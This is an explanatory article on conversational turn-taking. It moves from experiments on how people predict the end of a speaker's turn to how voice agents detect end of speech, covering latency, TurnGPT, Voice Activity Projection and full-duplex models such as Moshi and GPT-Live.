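When people can finish planning their answer before a question ends, their delays shrink to those of ordinary conversation. In another experiment that Corps and colleagues describe, participants looked at four objects and answered questions such as "Do you have a green sweater?" If all four objects were the same colour, participants could settle on an answer at the word "green", about 730 ms before the question ended, and they replied 215 ms after it ended on average. If the colours differed, they had to wait for the noun and took 297 ms. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking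 in question-answer sequences* reports that people delay readying the tongue and other speech organs even when they plan early.

### Cues that a turn is ending

A listener with a reply ready still has to decide when to start speaking. De Ruiter, Mitterer and Enfield (2006), in *Projecting the end of a speaker's turn*, tested whether words or intonation matter more for this decision. They recorded Dutch friends talking from separate soundproof cabins, then played single turns to other people, who had to press a button at the moment each turn ended, anticipating the end if they could.

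People predicted the end of a turn as accurately with the pitch flattened as with the original recording. They did significantly worse when the pitch was intact but the words were unrecognisable, and worse still when both cues were removed. De Ruiter and colleagues concluded that listeners need words and grammar to make this prediction, and that intonation is neither necessary nor sufficient. Grammar can help listeners predict the end well in advance. For example, a turn that begins with "if" or "whenever" usually has a second clause to come.

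But the flattened recordings still contained the timing of the original speech, including any drawn-out final syllables. Bögels and Torreira (2015), in *Listeners use intonational phrase boundaries to project turn ends in spoken interaction*, tested final intonation more directly, using pairs of questions such as "So you're a student?" and "So you're a student at Radboud University?" In the short question, the last syllable of "student" is longer and reaches a higher pitch.

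Levinson and Torreira report that when the researchers spliced the "student" from the short question into the middle of the long one, listeners often pressed the button too early. When the long question broke off after its own "student", the grammar was complete but the intonation was not, and people pressed about 400 ms after the end, apparently in reaction to the silence. With complete intonation, they pressed after about 100 ms.

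Words and intonation seem to work together, with grammar marking where a turn could end and the sound of the last syllables helping to show whether it does. De Ruiter and colleagues cite researchers who concluded that interviewers often interrupted Margaret Thatcher because her pitch tended to drop sharply in mid-turn, which misled listeners into thinking she had finished. The experimental evidence is narrower because it comes from Dutch listeners who pressed buttons rather than replying. *Timing in Conversation* warns that researchers know little about which cues people attend to in real conversation.

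Meaning matters too, since a turn has to be complete as an action. De Ruiter and colleagues summarise a study of American group conversation in which Ford and Thompson marked every point where grammar, intonation and action were all complete. Nearly three quarters of the 198 speaker changes came at these points. Only about half of the points led to a change, as expected if they allow a new speaker to start but don't require it.

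Earlier talk can also help people predict when a turn will end. In *Turn-end Estimation in Conversational Turn-taking*, Bögels and Torreira found that hearing or reading what came before generally improved people's estimates, but only for short turns. In *The Duration of a Turn Cannot be Used to Predict When It Ends*, Threlkeld and de Ruiter (2022) measured turns in seconds, words and syllables, and found that the length of a turn so far does not help predict its end.

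The evidence on visible cues is weaker. Speakers often look away while they talk and look back at the listener towards the end, but Levinson and Torreira say it is hard to show that this look hands over the turn. Gaze may instead mark the start and end of longer sequences, such as a question and its answer. The end of a hand gesture may also help, though in 2015 Levinson and Torreira knew of no experiment that confirmed it. Neither cue can be essential, because people take turns without them on the telephone.

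Researchers can estimate when a listener decides to speak from when they breathe in. Torreira, Bögels and Levinson (2015), in *Breathing for answering*, measured the chest movements of seven pairs of Dutch speakers. When people breathed in before answering, the breath typically began just after the question ended, about 15 ms later according to Levinson and Torreira. A decision to inhale takes 140 to 320 ms to reach the chest muscles, so people must have made it before the question ended. Breathing in also delays the answer; the most common gap between question and answer was 576 ms with an in-breath and 100 ms without one.

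### Signals or projection

In Starkey Duncan's rival account, the listener may speak once the speaker has signalled the handover. De Ruiter and colleagues object that a smooth change in Duncan's scheme requires three signals, two from the speaker and one from the listener in between, and that people don't have time for them. Duncan found at least one of his cues at nearly every change of speaker, but this doesn't show that listeners relied on the cues, because grammatical and intonational units tend to end at the same place.

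Levinson and Torreira compare Duncan's scheme to a two-way radio on which each person says "over". People overlap often and in predictable places, whereas under this scheme they would overlap only when someone gave the signal by mistake or ignored it. Levinson (2023), in *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, writes that listeners judge the end of a turn from many scattered features, although one might have expected languages to develop such a signal because people take turns so fast. In the plan, hold and launch account, Duncan's cues only trigger a reply that the listener has already prepared.

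### Could people be reacting to silence?

Heldner and Edlund questioned whether fast turn-taking requires people to predict the end of a turn. Under ideal conditions, a person can make a prepared sound about 200 ms after a signal. They argued that in the 41% to 45% of speaker changes with a longer interval than that, the next speaker could have been reacting to the end of speech or to the intonation just before it. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but Heldner and Edlund didn't claim that people do react this way.

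They also accepted that listeners predict what a speaker is going to say and prepare replies in advance. But they doubted that people can predict the length of an utterance to within a fraction of a second, and knew of no study showing this.

Levinson and Torreira reply that 200 ms is too low a threshold. Because consonants also contain silences, a listener needs about 200 ms to recognise a silence as the end of speech. Producing a prepared vowel then takes at least another 200 ms, or about 350 ms if the speaker has to choose between two prepared responses. The total is 400 to 550 ms, but most of the intervals in Heldner and Edlund's data were below 500 ms. On these figures, reaction to silence could explain only a minority of speaker changes.

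Torreira and Bögels (2022), in *Vocal reaction times to speech offsets*, asked 23 Dutch speakers to say "ja" as fast as possible when a speech-like sound stopped. When neither intonation nor rhythm signalled that the sound was about to stop, they took 283 ms on average, and only 3% of responses came within 200 ms. They responded faster when there was a warning, and earlier warnings led to faster responses.

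This result supports Levinson and Torreira on the shortest gaps, which can hardly be reactions to silence. But 283 ms is well below their minimum of 400 ms, so a listener with a single word ready could react to silence in a fair number of ordinary gaps. The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests, because both accept that people predict content early, and Levinson and Torreira explain the usual short gap as the time it takes to react to cues in the last half second of the turn.

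### What gaps can show about planning

Both sides of that dispute rely on the lengths of gaps, and Corps and colleagues doubt that these are good enough evidence. They estimate that a listener needs about 300 ms to understand the other person and 600 ms to prepare a reply. For the listener to reply after a gap of 200 ms, the other person's stretch of speech would have to last at least 700 ms. But about half of the stretches in their German recordings and two thirds in their Dutch ones were shorter than 900 ms, even with backchannels excluded. The next person still started almost at once, on average 54 ms before the end of the previous stretch in German and 66 ms after it in Dutch.

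Often that person was continuing a turn they had begun earlier, not replying. In one of their American examples, Phil keeps arranging a lunch while Brad, in between, worries about upsetting somebody else. Neither has to plan a response to the other's last few words. Speakers also continue their own turns when they carry on after an "mm-hm". By a strict count, such continuations made up 30% of the stretches in the American recordings and almost half in the Dutch ones.

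The criticism applies to any study that marks a new turn whenever a different person is heard, including Heldner and Edlund's. It doesn't apply to Stivers and colleagues' study of yes–no questions, because an answer has to respond to its question. The puzzle therefore remains for questions and answers, where the average gap was about 200 ms. Corps and colleagues also concede that their estimate of 900 ms is rough, since shared knowledge and context may help people plan faster in conversation than in a laboratory.

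Other influences make the gap between turns harder to interpret. Roberts, Torreira and Levinson analysed the Switchboard calls in *The effects of processing and sequence organization on the timing of turn taking* (2015) and found that timing depended on both how hard the turns were to process and their function in the conversation. They also note that a speaker can begin with "uh" or "um" before the plan is complete. The speaker may therefore still be planning after a short gap, and a long gap may reflect reluctance.

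Early planning is also difficult to test in free conversation because it can be hard to tell when a question becomes answerable. Corps and colleagues cite a later study by Bögels that used spontaneous interview questions. Two coders tried to identify the word at which each answer became possible, and at first they agreed only 57% of the time.

### Machines that wait for silence

Many voice systems have waited for a silence of fixed length before replying. Heldner and Edlund reported in 2010 that this threshold was often 500 or 1,000 ms. In most human speaker changes, the next person starts sooner than that. A silence of 500 ms is also poor evidence that a turn has ended. In Heldner and Edlund's two Map Task collections, 56% to 60% of the pauses within one speaker's talk were longer than 500 ms, so a system with that threshold would have interrupted the speaker during them.

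With a threshold of 500 ms, a system that heard Ana's question would start work at 2.5 seconds, after Ben had begun to answer. A faster language model would shorten the wait after that point, but not the first half second. To answer as quickly as Ben, the system would have to prepare a reply before the question was finished, discard it if the question took an unexpected turn, and predict when the question would end. Models such as TurnGPT and Voice Activity Projection address the last of these tasks. The system would also have to hold back a finished reply, since Heldner and Edlund found in informal tests that very short gaps before a machine's response were sometimes highly disturbing to people.

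A full-duplex model, like the one behind ChatGPT's voice mode, can start work on a reply before the user stops speaking. How soon it can answer well still depends on how much of the reply it can work out by then.

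## Detecting that a user has finished speaking

A system that waits for silence needs only a voice activity detector, which labels each short slice of incoming sound as speech or not, and a timer, which starts whenever speech stops. If the timer reaches a fixed threshold before speech resumes, the system treats the turn as over and starts its reply. Engineers call this decision endpointing. *A Survey of Recent Advances on Turn-taking Modeling in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) gives 700 ms as an example threshold.

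A voice activity detector can't distinguish a speaker who has finished from one who is looking for a word, because both are silent. *TamilEOT* (2026), a paper on telephone speech in Tamil, notes that a short silence threshold cuts off people who pause, while a long one delays the response to every finished turn just to allow for those pauses.

### Choosing a threshold

In this invented example, a caller pauses ten times while making requests to a restaurant's voice agent. The pauses last 150, 250, 300, 400, 450, 550, 650, 800, 900 and 1,300 ms, and the agent cuts in whenever one lasts longer than its threshold.

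| Threshold (ms) | Pauses in which the agent cuts in | Silence after every finished turn before the system responds (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 of 10 | 500 |
| 700 | 3 of 10 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 1 of 10 | 1,000 |

One of the requests is "I'd like a table for four" (650 ms pause) "on Friday" (800 ms pause) "if you've got one outside." With a silence threshold of 500 ms, the agent starts answering after "four", perhaps by offering a table tonight. At 700 ms, it waits through the first pause but answers after "Friday" and books a table indoors. At 1,000 ms, it receives the whole request, but the caller also has to wait a full second after every "yes".

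Real pauses can be harder to accommodate than those in the invented example. In the Turkish recordings used in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), the median pause inside a turn was also 500 ms, but a system with a fixed threshold would have had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of the pauses.

The length of a silence is also a misleading cue. Threlkeld, Umair and de Ruiter (2022), in *Using Transition Duration to Improve Turn-taking in Conversational Agents*, measured 4,563 silences of up to a second in Switchboard telephone calls, all at points where the speaker had completed a unit. The silence averaged 311 ms when the other person spoke next and 462 ms when the same person continued. They fitted a curve to the share of silences that ended in a change of speaker, where *t* is the length of the silence in milliseconds:

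P(change) = 0.933 − 0.00148*t* + 0.00000097*t*²

In human conversation, the share of silences after which the other person speaks falls from about 79% at 100 ms to a low of about 37% near 760 ms, then rises slightly. An agent with a 700 ms threshold therefore starts to respond close to the point where the original speaker is most likely to resume.

### Adding up the delay

The threshold is only part of the wait. In a chained system, a speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. Jacoby, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human Latency Conversational Turns for Spoken Avatar Systems*, estimated the delay for the faster services of the time:

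| Stage | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition, to a final transcript | 650 |
| Language model, for a reply of up to 60 tokens | 250–650 |
| Speech synthesis | 80–100 |
| Total | 980–1,400 |

The total is five to seven times the usual human gap of 200 ms, before any network delay. The recogniser can work while the silence timer runs, so only the slower of the two affects the total. A silence threshold of 1,000 ms raises the total to between 1,330 and 1,750 ms. A threshold of 500 ms leaves it unchanged, because the system still has to wait for the transcript.

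*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from late 2026 of chained agents built with two open-source frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit Agents. A program played recorded lines from a Mexican trucker haggling over a freight rate and timed how long a listener would wait for a proper answer. The median wait was 2,616 ms with Pipecat and 3,090 ms with LiveKit. Many replies required a tool call, such as checking a price, which added about a second. Without a tool call, the medians were 1,807 ms and 2,110 ms, at least nine times the human gap.

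Speech recognition no longer delays these systems. It took about 230 ms and almost always finished before the system decided that the turn was over. The language model took about 680 ms to produce the first piece of its reply. Sending audio back and forth took about 640 ms for LiveKit, which ran over the internet, and 190 ms for Pipecat, which ran on the same computer as the test program. The frameworks' own logs left out most of this transport time, so they understated the user's wait by 22% for LiveKit and 9% for Pipecat.

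Popoca Moran and colleagues also tested GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model. It has no separate turn detector, but its median wait was still 2,445 ms, not reliably different from Pipecat's. According to the model's own timestamps, it began to answer 800 ms after the end of the line. Most of the remaining delay was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service.

### Predicting a change of speaker from words

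People avoid much of this wait by predicting how a turn will end. In *TurnGPT*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) gave a language model a version of that ability. They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on conversation transcripts without punctuation or capital letters. A special token at the start of each turn identified the speaker.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In TurnGPT those tokens include speaker markers, so after each word the model also gives the probability that the speaker changes there. That probability is higher where speakers in the training data often changed after similar words, so nobody has to label transition relevance places by hand.

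Ekstedt and Skantze illustrate this with an invented dialogue. One person says "yesterday we met in the park", the other asks "okay when will you meet again", and the first answers "tomorrow". TurnGPT gave a low probability of a change of speaker after "yesterday" and a high one after "tomorrow", although each is a single word for a day. The probability was also low after "when will you meet", which is a complete question but an odd one to ask about people who have just met. An older kind of neural network that used context less well gave fairly high probabilities after both "yesterday" and "meet".

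The TurnGPT paper scores its model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real speaker changes it detected and the share of other positions it correctly classified as not being speaker changes. Guessing gives 50%. TurnGPT reached 91% on dialogues between users and automated assistants, many of them written, and 82% on unscripted speech. The paper uses the cut-off that scored best on the test data, which slightly inflates these results.

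Even 82% leaves many false alarms, because a turn has many words and only one end. The Switchboard turns in their data averaged 28 words. If the model had the same error rate on words that end a turn and words that don't, it would signal about five false endings per turn. Some would be at places where a listener could properly have started speaking, but an agent that acted on all of them would interrupt intolerably often.

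A later variant also uses the planned reply as input. *Response-conditioned Turn-taking Prediction* (2023) trained TurnGPT with the next speaker's response placed before the conversation, because the right moment to speak depends partly on what one has to say. According to Castillo-López and colleagues, this helps most when the turn is a question that the response answers.

### Openings that nobody takes

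TurnGPT learned from places where the speaker changed, so it had no labelled examples of openings that listeners pass up. Umair and colleagues used their listeners' responses to test whether language models could find these openings. After each word in a turn, they gave each model all the words so far and asked whether a listener could respond there. A place counted as an opening if more than 30% of the listeners had responded there.

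GPT-4o did best of the seven models, but only about 14% of the places it picked were openings, and it found only about 17% of the openings the listeners had identified. Phi-3, a small model, found 92% of them, but only because it answered yes almost everywhere. The comparison was uneven because the listeners heard the speech, while the models received only the words.

Models of about the same age did much better when given whole sentences. Pinto and Belpaeme's *Predictive Turn-Taking* gave five models each sentence with the conversation so far and asked whether the speaker had yielded the turn. On Switchboard, the models scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses, while GPT-4o scored 0.15 in Umair and colleagues' test. Recognising a finished sentence is evidently much easier for a model than spotting openings word by word. But the five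 models took between 0.6 and 4 seconds on average to answer, far too long for a decision that people make in a fraction of a second.

The 2024 result is now partly out of date. In September 2026, *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026) used the same recordings with a less strict definition of an opening. Prompting six open models still gave results close to chance, even when the prompt included the words the speaker was about to say. Training a model on labelled examples helped only a little, and adding more examples did not reliably help further.

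A different approach worked much better. Instead of asking a model where the openings are, Umair and de Ruiter used it to track how far the words so far limit what could follow:

1. After each word, a language model writes *K* possible continuations, 25 in the main test.
2. A second model converts each continuation into a list of numbers, such that continuations with similar meanings get similar numbers. This gives a similarity score *S* for every pair.
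3. The scores are combined into one measure of uncertainty: *U* = −(1/*K*) Σᵤ log Σᵥ exp(*S*ᵤᵥ/*τ*), where *u* and *v* run over the continuations and *τ* sets how much the closest pairs count. The more alike the continuations, the lower *U* is.
4. A simple rule compares the latest change in *U* with the changes just before it, and marks an opening if the latest one is unusually large.

A speaker who has said "We're out of", for instance, might next say "milk", "petrol" or "time". After "We're out of milk, so could you", most continuations involve going to the shop, so *U* drops. The rule also reacts to sudden rises in *U*, which can occur when a speaker extends a turn in an unexpected direction.

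Umair and de Ruiter scored all the methods with a variant of F1 that penalises false alarms more than misses, because a false alarm can make an agent interrupt. The new method averaged 0.545 across 2,304 combinations of settings, compared with 0.22 for the best prompt and 0.27 for the best trained model. When they kept the rule but measured uncertainty about the exact words instead of their meaning, the average fell to about 0.32, so the method seems to depend on meaning.

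This is strong evidence that text contains more information about openings than the 2024 test suggested. But it comes from only 55 turns of American English, and the models were well behind the best of 2026. The method also has to generate and compare several continuations after every word. Two continuations worked nearly as well as 25, but Umair and de Ruiter have not yet run the method in a live system.

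### Why fluent speech is difficult

*Analysing the role of lexical and temporal information in turn-taking through predictability* (Leishman, Wallbridge and Bell, 2026), a study from the University of Edinburgh, examined where predictions from words and their timing go wrong. The researchers trained PairwiseTurnGPT, which links two copies of GPT-2, one for each speaker, on about 12,700 telephone conversations. Unlike TurnGPT, it receives the two speakers' words aligned in time, so it can represent overlap. They then examined the probability it gave to the end of a turn, both at real endings and before them, in telephone conversations it had not seen.

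The model was most prone to predict an ending too early when the speech was fluent, probably because fluent speech contains many points where a sentence could be complete. Fluency, measured by how predictable the wording was, accounted for 79% of the explained variation in these premature predictions. In hesitant speech with a gap before the next speaker, the model's predictions often remained uncertain until two or three tokens before the end. Longer turns reduced the problem, presumably because they supply more context.

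If a caller says "I'd like to cancel my order. The second one, not the first," a detector that relies on words may well end the turn after "order", even though the caller spoke clearly and without hesitating. Users might produce short, well-formed sentences like this when they are trying to speak clearly to a machine.

The strongest cue at real turn endings was that the other person had already started talking. This cue is of little use to an agent deciding whether to start, because the agent is that other person. The measured features explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well the model recognised real endings. The model could largely tell backchannels from turn endings, but it could not tell a supportive interjection from an attempt to take over.

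Leishman and colleagues suggest that intonation may settle many of these cases, which is consistent with the spliced-recording experiments in the previous section. They did not compare their model with one that receives sound, and GPT-2 is old, so some of the errors may come from the model rather than from the limits of words and timing.

### Forecasting both speakers' activity

Another line of work starts from audio. In *Voice Activity Projection*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) trained a model to forecast which of two people will be speaking over the next two seconds. The training requires no human labeling because the recordings already show who spoke next.

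The model divides the two seconds into four bins for each person. The bins get longer because the more distant future is harder to predict. In the version that *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* (2024) describes, a bin counts as speech (1) if the person is speaking for more than half of it, and otherwise as silence (0). One possible forecast is:

| | 0–200 ms | 200–600 ms | 600–1,200 ms | 1,200–2,000 ms |
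|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this pattern, the user is about to stop, and the agent starts roughly 600 ms from now. Eight bins with two values each allow 2⁸ = 256 such patterns, or states, and the model assigns a probability to each one many times a second.

A program decides by adding up the probabilities of the states that represent the same outcome. When both people are silent, it compares the states in which only the agent speaks in the last two bins with those in which only the user does. That person may be speaking or silent in each of the first two bins, so there are four states on each side. For example, if the agent's four states add up to 0.24 and the user's to 0.06, the program treats a change of speaker as more likely. While the user is still talking, the program also counts states like the one in the table, in which the user goes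 on a little longer. To predict a backchannel, it adds up the states in which the listener speaks briefly and the current speaker is still talking at the end.

An earlier method predicted each bin separately, which made its forecasts ambiguous. A probability of 0.5 in every bin could mean that either person might speak next or that both would speak at once. Forecasting whole states removes this ambiguity, and it improved the prediction of backchannels the most.

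In tests on Switchboard, the model scored 0.90 on deciding who would speak after a silence, but always predicting that the same person would continue scored 0.84. On changes of speaker alone, the model scored only 0.51. Compared with guessing, it did better at predicting a change while someone was still speaking, which a silence threshold can't do. Castillo-López and colleagues report that such models do poorly in languages they were not trained on, although part of the difference depends on how researchers mark where speech starts and ends.

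### Both methods in a robot

TurnGPT uses only words, while Voice Activity Projection works from sound and captures little of what an earlier question called for. Skantze and Irfan combined the two models in Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025).

They reduced the 256 states to two numbers. One gives the likelier speaker over the next 600 ms, and the other the likelier speaker from then until two seconds ahead. *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Turn-Taking in Social Robots* (2026) summarises its forecasts in much the same way. The system then worked as follows:

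1. As the user talks, TurnGPT estimates after each new piece of transcript whether the turn could be complete. If the probability is at least 0.2, or if no new words have arrived for 0.2 seconds, the system starts preparing a reply.
2. If the user goes on, the system compares the new transcript with the old one. It discards the prepared reply and starts again only if the meaning has changed enough.
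3. Once the user is silent and both numbers have favoured the robot for half a second, the robot may speak, provided that a reply is ready.
4. If the sound-based forecast keeps favouring the user, a timer decides. Its length depends on how complete the words seem to TurnGPT, up to a maximum of 3 seconds.
5. If the user speaks while the robot is talking and both numbers favour the user, the robot stops at the next word. If only the nearer one does, as with a "yeah", the robot carries on.

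Thirty-nine adults discussed ethical dilemmas with the robot for seven minutes using this system and seven minutes using a conventional one. The conventional system waited for about a second of silence, then took half a second for the language model and a second for speech synthesis. A red light showed when it was not listening, and users could not interrupt it.

The median response time fell from 2.7 to 1.5 seconds, and the share of the robot's turns that participants marked as interruptions fell from 16.6% to 6.9%. With a silence threshold, improving one of these figures normally worsens the other. Response times clustered at 0.6 seconds, when everything worked; at around 1.5 seconds, when the reply probably wasn't ready; and at around 3 seconds, when neither model had detected the end of the turn.

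Participants found the new system more fluent and humanlike, and 27 of the 39 preferred it. But they did not rate it as significantly quicker to respond. Skantze and Irfan suggest this is because the robot asked most of the questions, and people don't mind someone pausing to think of the next one.

The study shows that the full system worked better than the conventional one, but not how much each part contributed. Some of the gain in speed must come from preparing replies early, which the conventional system did not do. Skantze and Irfan argue that without a turn-taking model, early preparation would have led to more interruptions. The fall in interruptions is better evidence for the prediction methods than the gain in speed is.

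### Detectors in use in 2026

Current chained systems usually keep the silence timer and add a model that estimates whether the turn sounds or reads as complete. The model runs after a short silence. If the turn seems complete, the system replies at once. Otherwise, it allows a longer silence before replying. A caller who says "My number is" therefore gets more time than one who says "That's all, thanks".

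Smart Turn, the detector in Pipecat, uses the last few seconds of sound and needs no transcript. *TamilEOT* calls Smart Turn's third version the most widely deployed open model of this kind. Some detectors only classify a turn as finished or unfinished, but Smart Turn gives a probability, which lets developers choose how cautious the agent should be (*TurnFSM for Full-Duplex Dialogue System*, 2026). LiveKit introduced a detector in 2024 that applies a language model with 135 million parameters to the transcript (*Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, 2026).

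These detectors sometimes help only a little. In the Turkish study, a fixed threshold required a delay of 1.38 seconds, and a model trained to score the transcript cut that by only about 0.1 seconds. The gain is far smaller than in the robot study, probably in part because the Turkish model used only text and the comparison did not include early preparation of replies.

A detector can also add delay by mistaking a finished turn for an unfinished one. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, LiveKit's detector usually ended the turn after 578 ms, but in 31% of replies it made this mistake and the agent waited the full 2.5 seconds. All the lines came from one speaker of Mexican Spanish, so the rate may differ for other voices and languages. *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model with Primary Speaker Segmentation for Real-Time Conversational AI* (2026), which promotes a rival detector, measured a median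 delay of 900 ms for Smart Turn and describes Smart Turn as tuned to avoid false endings.

Language coverage is another limit. Smart Turn's released version does not support Tamil, so a developer serving Tamil speakers has to train a detector or fall back on the silence threshold. It is also hard to say which detector is best, because Castillo-López and colleagues found that 72% of the papers they reviewed did not compare their method with earlier ones.

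### What users notice

| What goes wrong | What the user experiences |
|---|---|
| The system takes a pause for the end of the turn | The agent talks over the user, or answers half a request |
| The system ends the turn after a complete sentence | The agent acts before hearing a condition or a correction |
| The system misses the end of the turn | Silence, which may sound like reluctance or a dropped call |
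| The system takes a backchannel for a turn | The agent stops, or treats "ok" as consent |

Users adapt to the first of these by hurrying. Fourteen participants in the robot study complained that the conventional system gave them less time to speak or made them rush. The problem is worse for people who pause for longer. Pinto and Belpaeme recorded seven Dutch speakers aged 75 and over talking with a robot, and found that pauses of more than 700 ms were characteristic of their speech.

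Mistakes about where a turn ends can also cost money. In the freight test, the trucker says in Spanish, "I was thinking eighteen thousand… no, eighteen thousand five hundred". An agent that ends the turn at the pause records eighteen thousand, which is the wrong price. In a separate set of calls, the test program said short words such as "ok" while the agent was talking. An "ok" led the agent to register an agreement in 3 of 15 calls with Pipecat and 2 of 15 with LiveKit, but in none of the 15 with GPT-Live. Any such agreement is a serious error, though 15 calls per system are too few to give a reliable rate.

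### When explicit boundaries are better

Some products can avoid the problem by letting the user mark the end of a turn, for instance by holding down a button while speaking. This suits dictation, noisy places and people who need time to find their words, because the agent can't mistake a pause for an ending. But it requires an extra action on every turn, which is awkward for someone driving or cooking.

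According to Pinto and Belpaeme, even a simple silence threshold usually works well for a single command, such as setting a timer, because the user knows what to say, says it without pausing and expects a short answer.

Some people also prefer to know when the machine is listening. In the robot study, nine of the 39 participants preferred the conventional system, and six said the red light helped them pace the conversation. Four others found it distracting. Skantze and Irfan suggest combining the light with the newer turn-taking system, which would keep the timing flexible and still show users what the robot is doing.

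An explicit boundary can also protect one important step in an otherwise free conversation. A freight agent could let the trucker pause, interrupt and murmur "ok", then read back the final price and require a clear yes before registering the deal.

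## Building models that listen while they speak

A turn-based voice system has to decide once per turn whether the user has finished, while a full-duplex model makes a smaller decision many times a second about what sound to produce next, which should usually be silence. The full-duplex model needs no separate detector for taking the floor, murmuring "mm-hm" or stopping when the user cuts in, because each is only a change in what it produces while the user's speech keeps arriving.

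A language model works on one sequence of tokens, but two people on a telephone line produce two streams of sound at once. Developers have dealt with this mismatch either by representing each moment with several tokens, some for each speaker, or by cutting time into slices and alternating between the speakers.

### Parallel streams

*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) described the first full-duplex spoken language model to run in real time. The model divides a conversation into steps of 80 ms and handles 17 tokens at each step: one for the text of its words, eight for the sound of its voice and eight for the sound of the user. The audio tokens come from a codec, a program that compresses sound into tokens and can convert them back.

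Every 80 ms, the system repeats the same loop:

1. The codec turns the newest 80 ms of the user's sound into eight tokens.
2. A large network, which began as a text model with 7 billion parameters, processes these together with everything that came before.
3. A small network picks Moshi's own tokens for the next step one at a time, first the text and then the voice.
4. The codec turns the voice tokens into sound.

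If *V*ₛ,ₖ is token *k* of step *s*, the model estimates

P(step *s*) = ∏ₖ P(*V*ₛ,ₖ | all earlier steps, *V*ₛ,₁ … *V*ₛ,ₖ₋₁)

The product covers all 17 tokens, but only the small network has to run for each one. The large network runs 12.5 times a second instead of more than 200. The model also learns to predict the user's tokens during training, but in a live conversation the system ignores those predictions and uses the user's actual audio.

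The text stream improves the quality of what Moshi says and also shows whether the model is speaking. A word takes fewer tokens as text than as sound, so the model fills the remaining steps with a padding token. In continuous English conversation, about 65% of the text tokens are padding. During the user's turn, the text stream is all padding and the model's voice tokens decode to near-silence. A different token marks the end of the padding just before a word, and developers can make the model start talking immediately by forcing it to pick that token. The user's speech has no text stream because transcribing it live would be difficult.

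Moshi's delay is 160 ms in theory and about 200 ms in practice, close to the usual human gap. This delay is only the time it needs to react to a sound. In slides for a talk, its developer, Kyutai, listed replying too quickly, staying silent and missing the point as remaining problems.

The original Moshi also had one fixed voice and no easy way to take on a role. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) made both the voice and the role adjustable without changing the architecture. Before the conversation starts, the model receives a short voice sample in its voice stream, with padding in its text stream. It then receives a description of the role in the text stream, with silence in the voice stream. During both steps, a steady tone replaces the user's audio. The model then continues in that voice and role, for instance as a named agent for a health insurer with three plans to sell.

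### Alternating slices

*Interaction Models*, a 2026 research preview from Thinking Machines, describes a model that handles input and output in a single sequence. The model takes in 200 ms of sound, video or text, generates 200 ms of output, takes in the next 200 ms, and so on. The company calls these slices micro-turns.

The blogger Sean Goedecke explains that such a model alternates between listening and speaking, because a language model is always either reading tokens or producing them. But its latest slice of output can play while the microphone records the next slice of input, so the user experiences both at the same time.

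Silence takes up space in this sequence, as speech does, so the model can track elapsed time. Unlike a text chatbot, it can follow a request such as "remind me to breathe in and out every four seconds". It can also speak in response to what it sees, such as by counting a user's push-ups. However, the slices are longer than Moshi's steps, so almost 200 ms pass before the model processes a sound that starts just after a slice begins.

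### One second of talk

In this invented example, a caller making a restaurant reservation says "on", hesitates, and continues with "Friday, if you've…". The table shows twelve of Moshi's steps, which cover 960 ms.

| Steps | Time (ms) | Caller | Model's text stream | Model's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0–160 | "on" | Padding | Near-silence |
| 3–5 | 160–400 | (silence) | Padding | Near-silence |
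| 6–8 | 400–640 | Most of "Friday" | Padding | Near-silence |
| 9 | 640–720 | End of "Friday" | End of padding | Near-silence |
| 10–12 | 720–960 | "if you've" | "mm", then padding | "mm" |

When the caller hesitates, the model receives an unfinished phrase followed by silence, and no timer starts. If the model has learned well, its most likely continuation is more silence. At step 9 it prepares to speak before it has received the end of "Friday", so it has to predict that the word is about to finish, much as a human listener would. The caller is already saying "if" when the model's "mm" comes. The overlap causes no trouble because the caller's sound keeps arriving in its own stream, and the model's text stream returns to padding.

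With 200 ms slices, the model would receive "on", then silence, then "Fri-", and generate silence after each. After the fourth slice, which contains "-day" and the start of "if", it could generate "mm". The caller would start to hear the "mm" at 800 ms at the earliest, slightly later than with Moshi.

The same loop gives the model many chances to speak at the wrong time. An 800 ms pause contains ten of Moshi's steps, and the model could start talking at any of them. If it had an independent 5% chance of doing so at each step, it would start talking during about 40% of such pauses (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Even at 1% per step, it would do so during about 10%.

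### GPT-Live and the model behind it

OpenAI describes GPT-Live as choosing many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. The launch post doesn't explain whether the model uses parallel streams or slices, but Uberti and Malkani describe the system around it in detail. Sound travels between the user's device and the voice model on its own path, with no turn detector. Anything that might be slow runs outside that path, so the conversation can continue during a slow search.

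Suppose a user asks which of tonight's trains to Leeds are late. The voice model hands the question to a larger text model:

1. When the call began, the server opened a session with the larger model and loaded the initial context into it, so no time goes on that now.
2. The voice model passes on the question and says something like "Let me check."
3. While the larger model searches, the user can add "only the ones after seven", and the voice model can acknowledge it.
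4. The result comes back, and the voice model works it into the conversation.

At launch, the larger model was GPT-5.5. Developers who use GPT-Live through OpenAI's API can choose another, such as GPT-6 Astra or a different company's model (OpenAI, September 2026). Thinking Machines has a similar arrangement, in which the live model sends the background model the whole conversation rather than a single question, and brings in the results when they suit what the user is doing.

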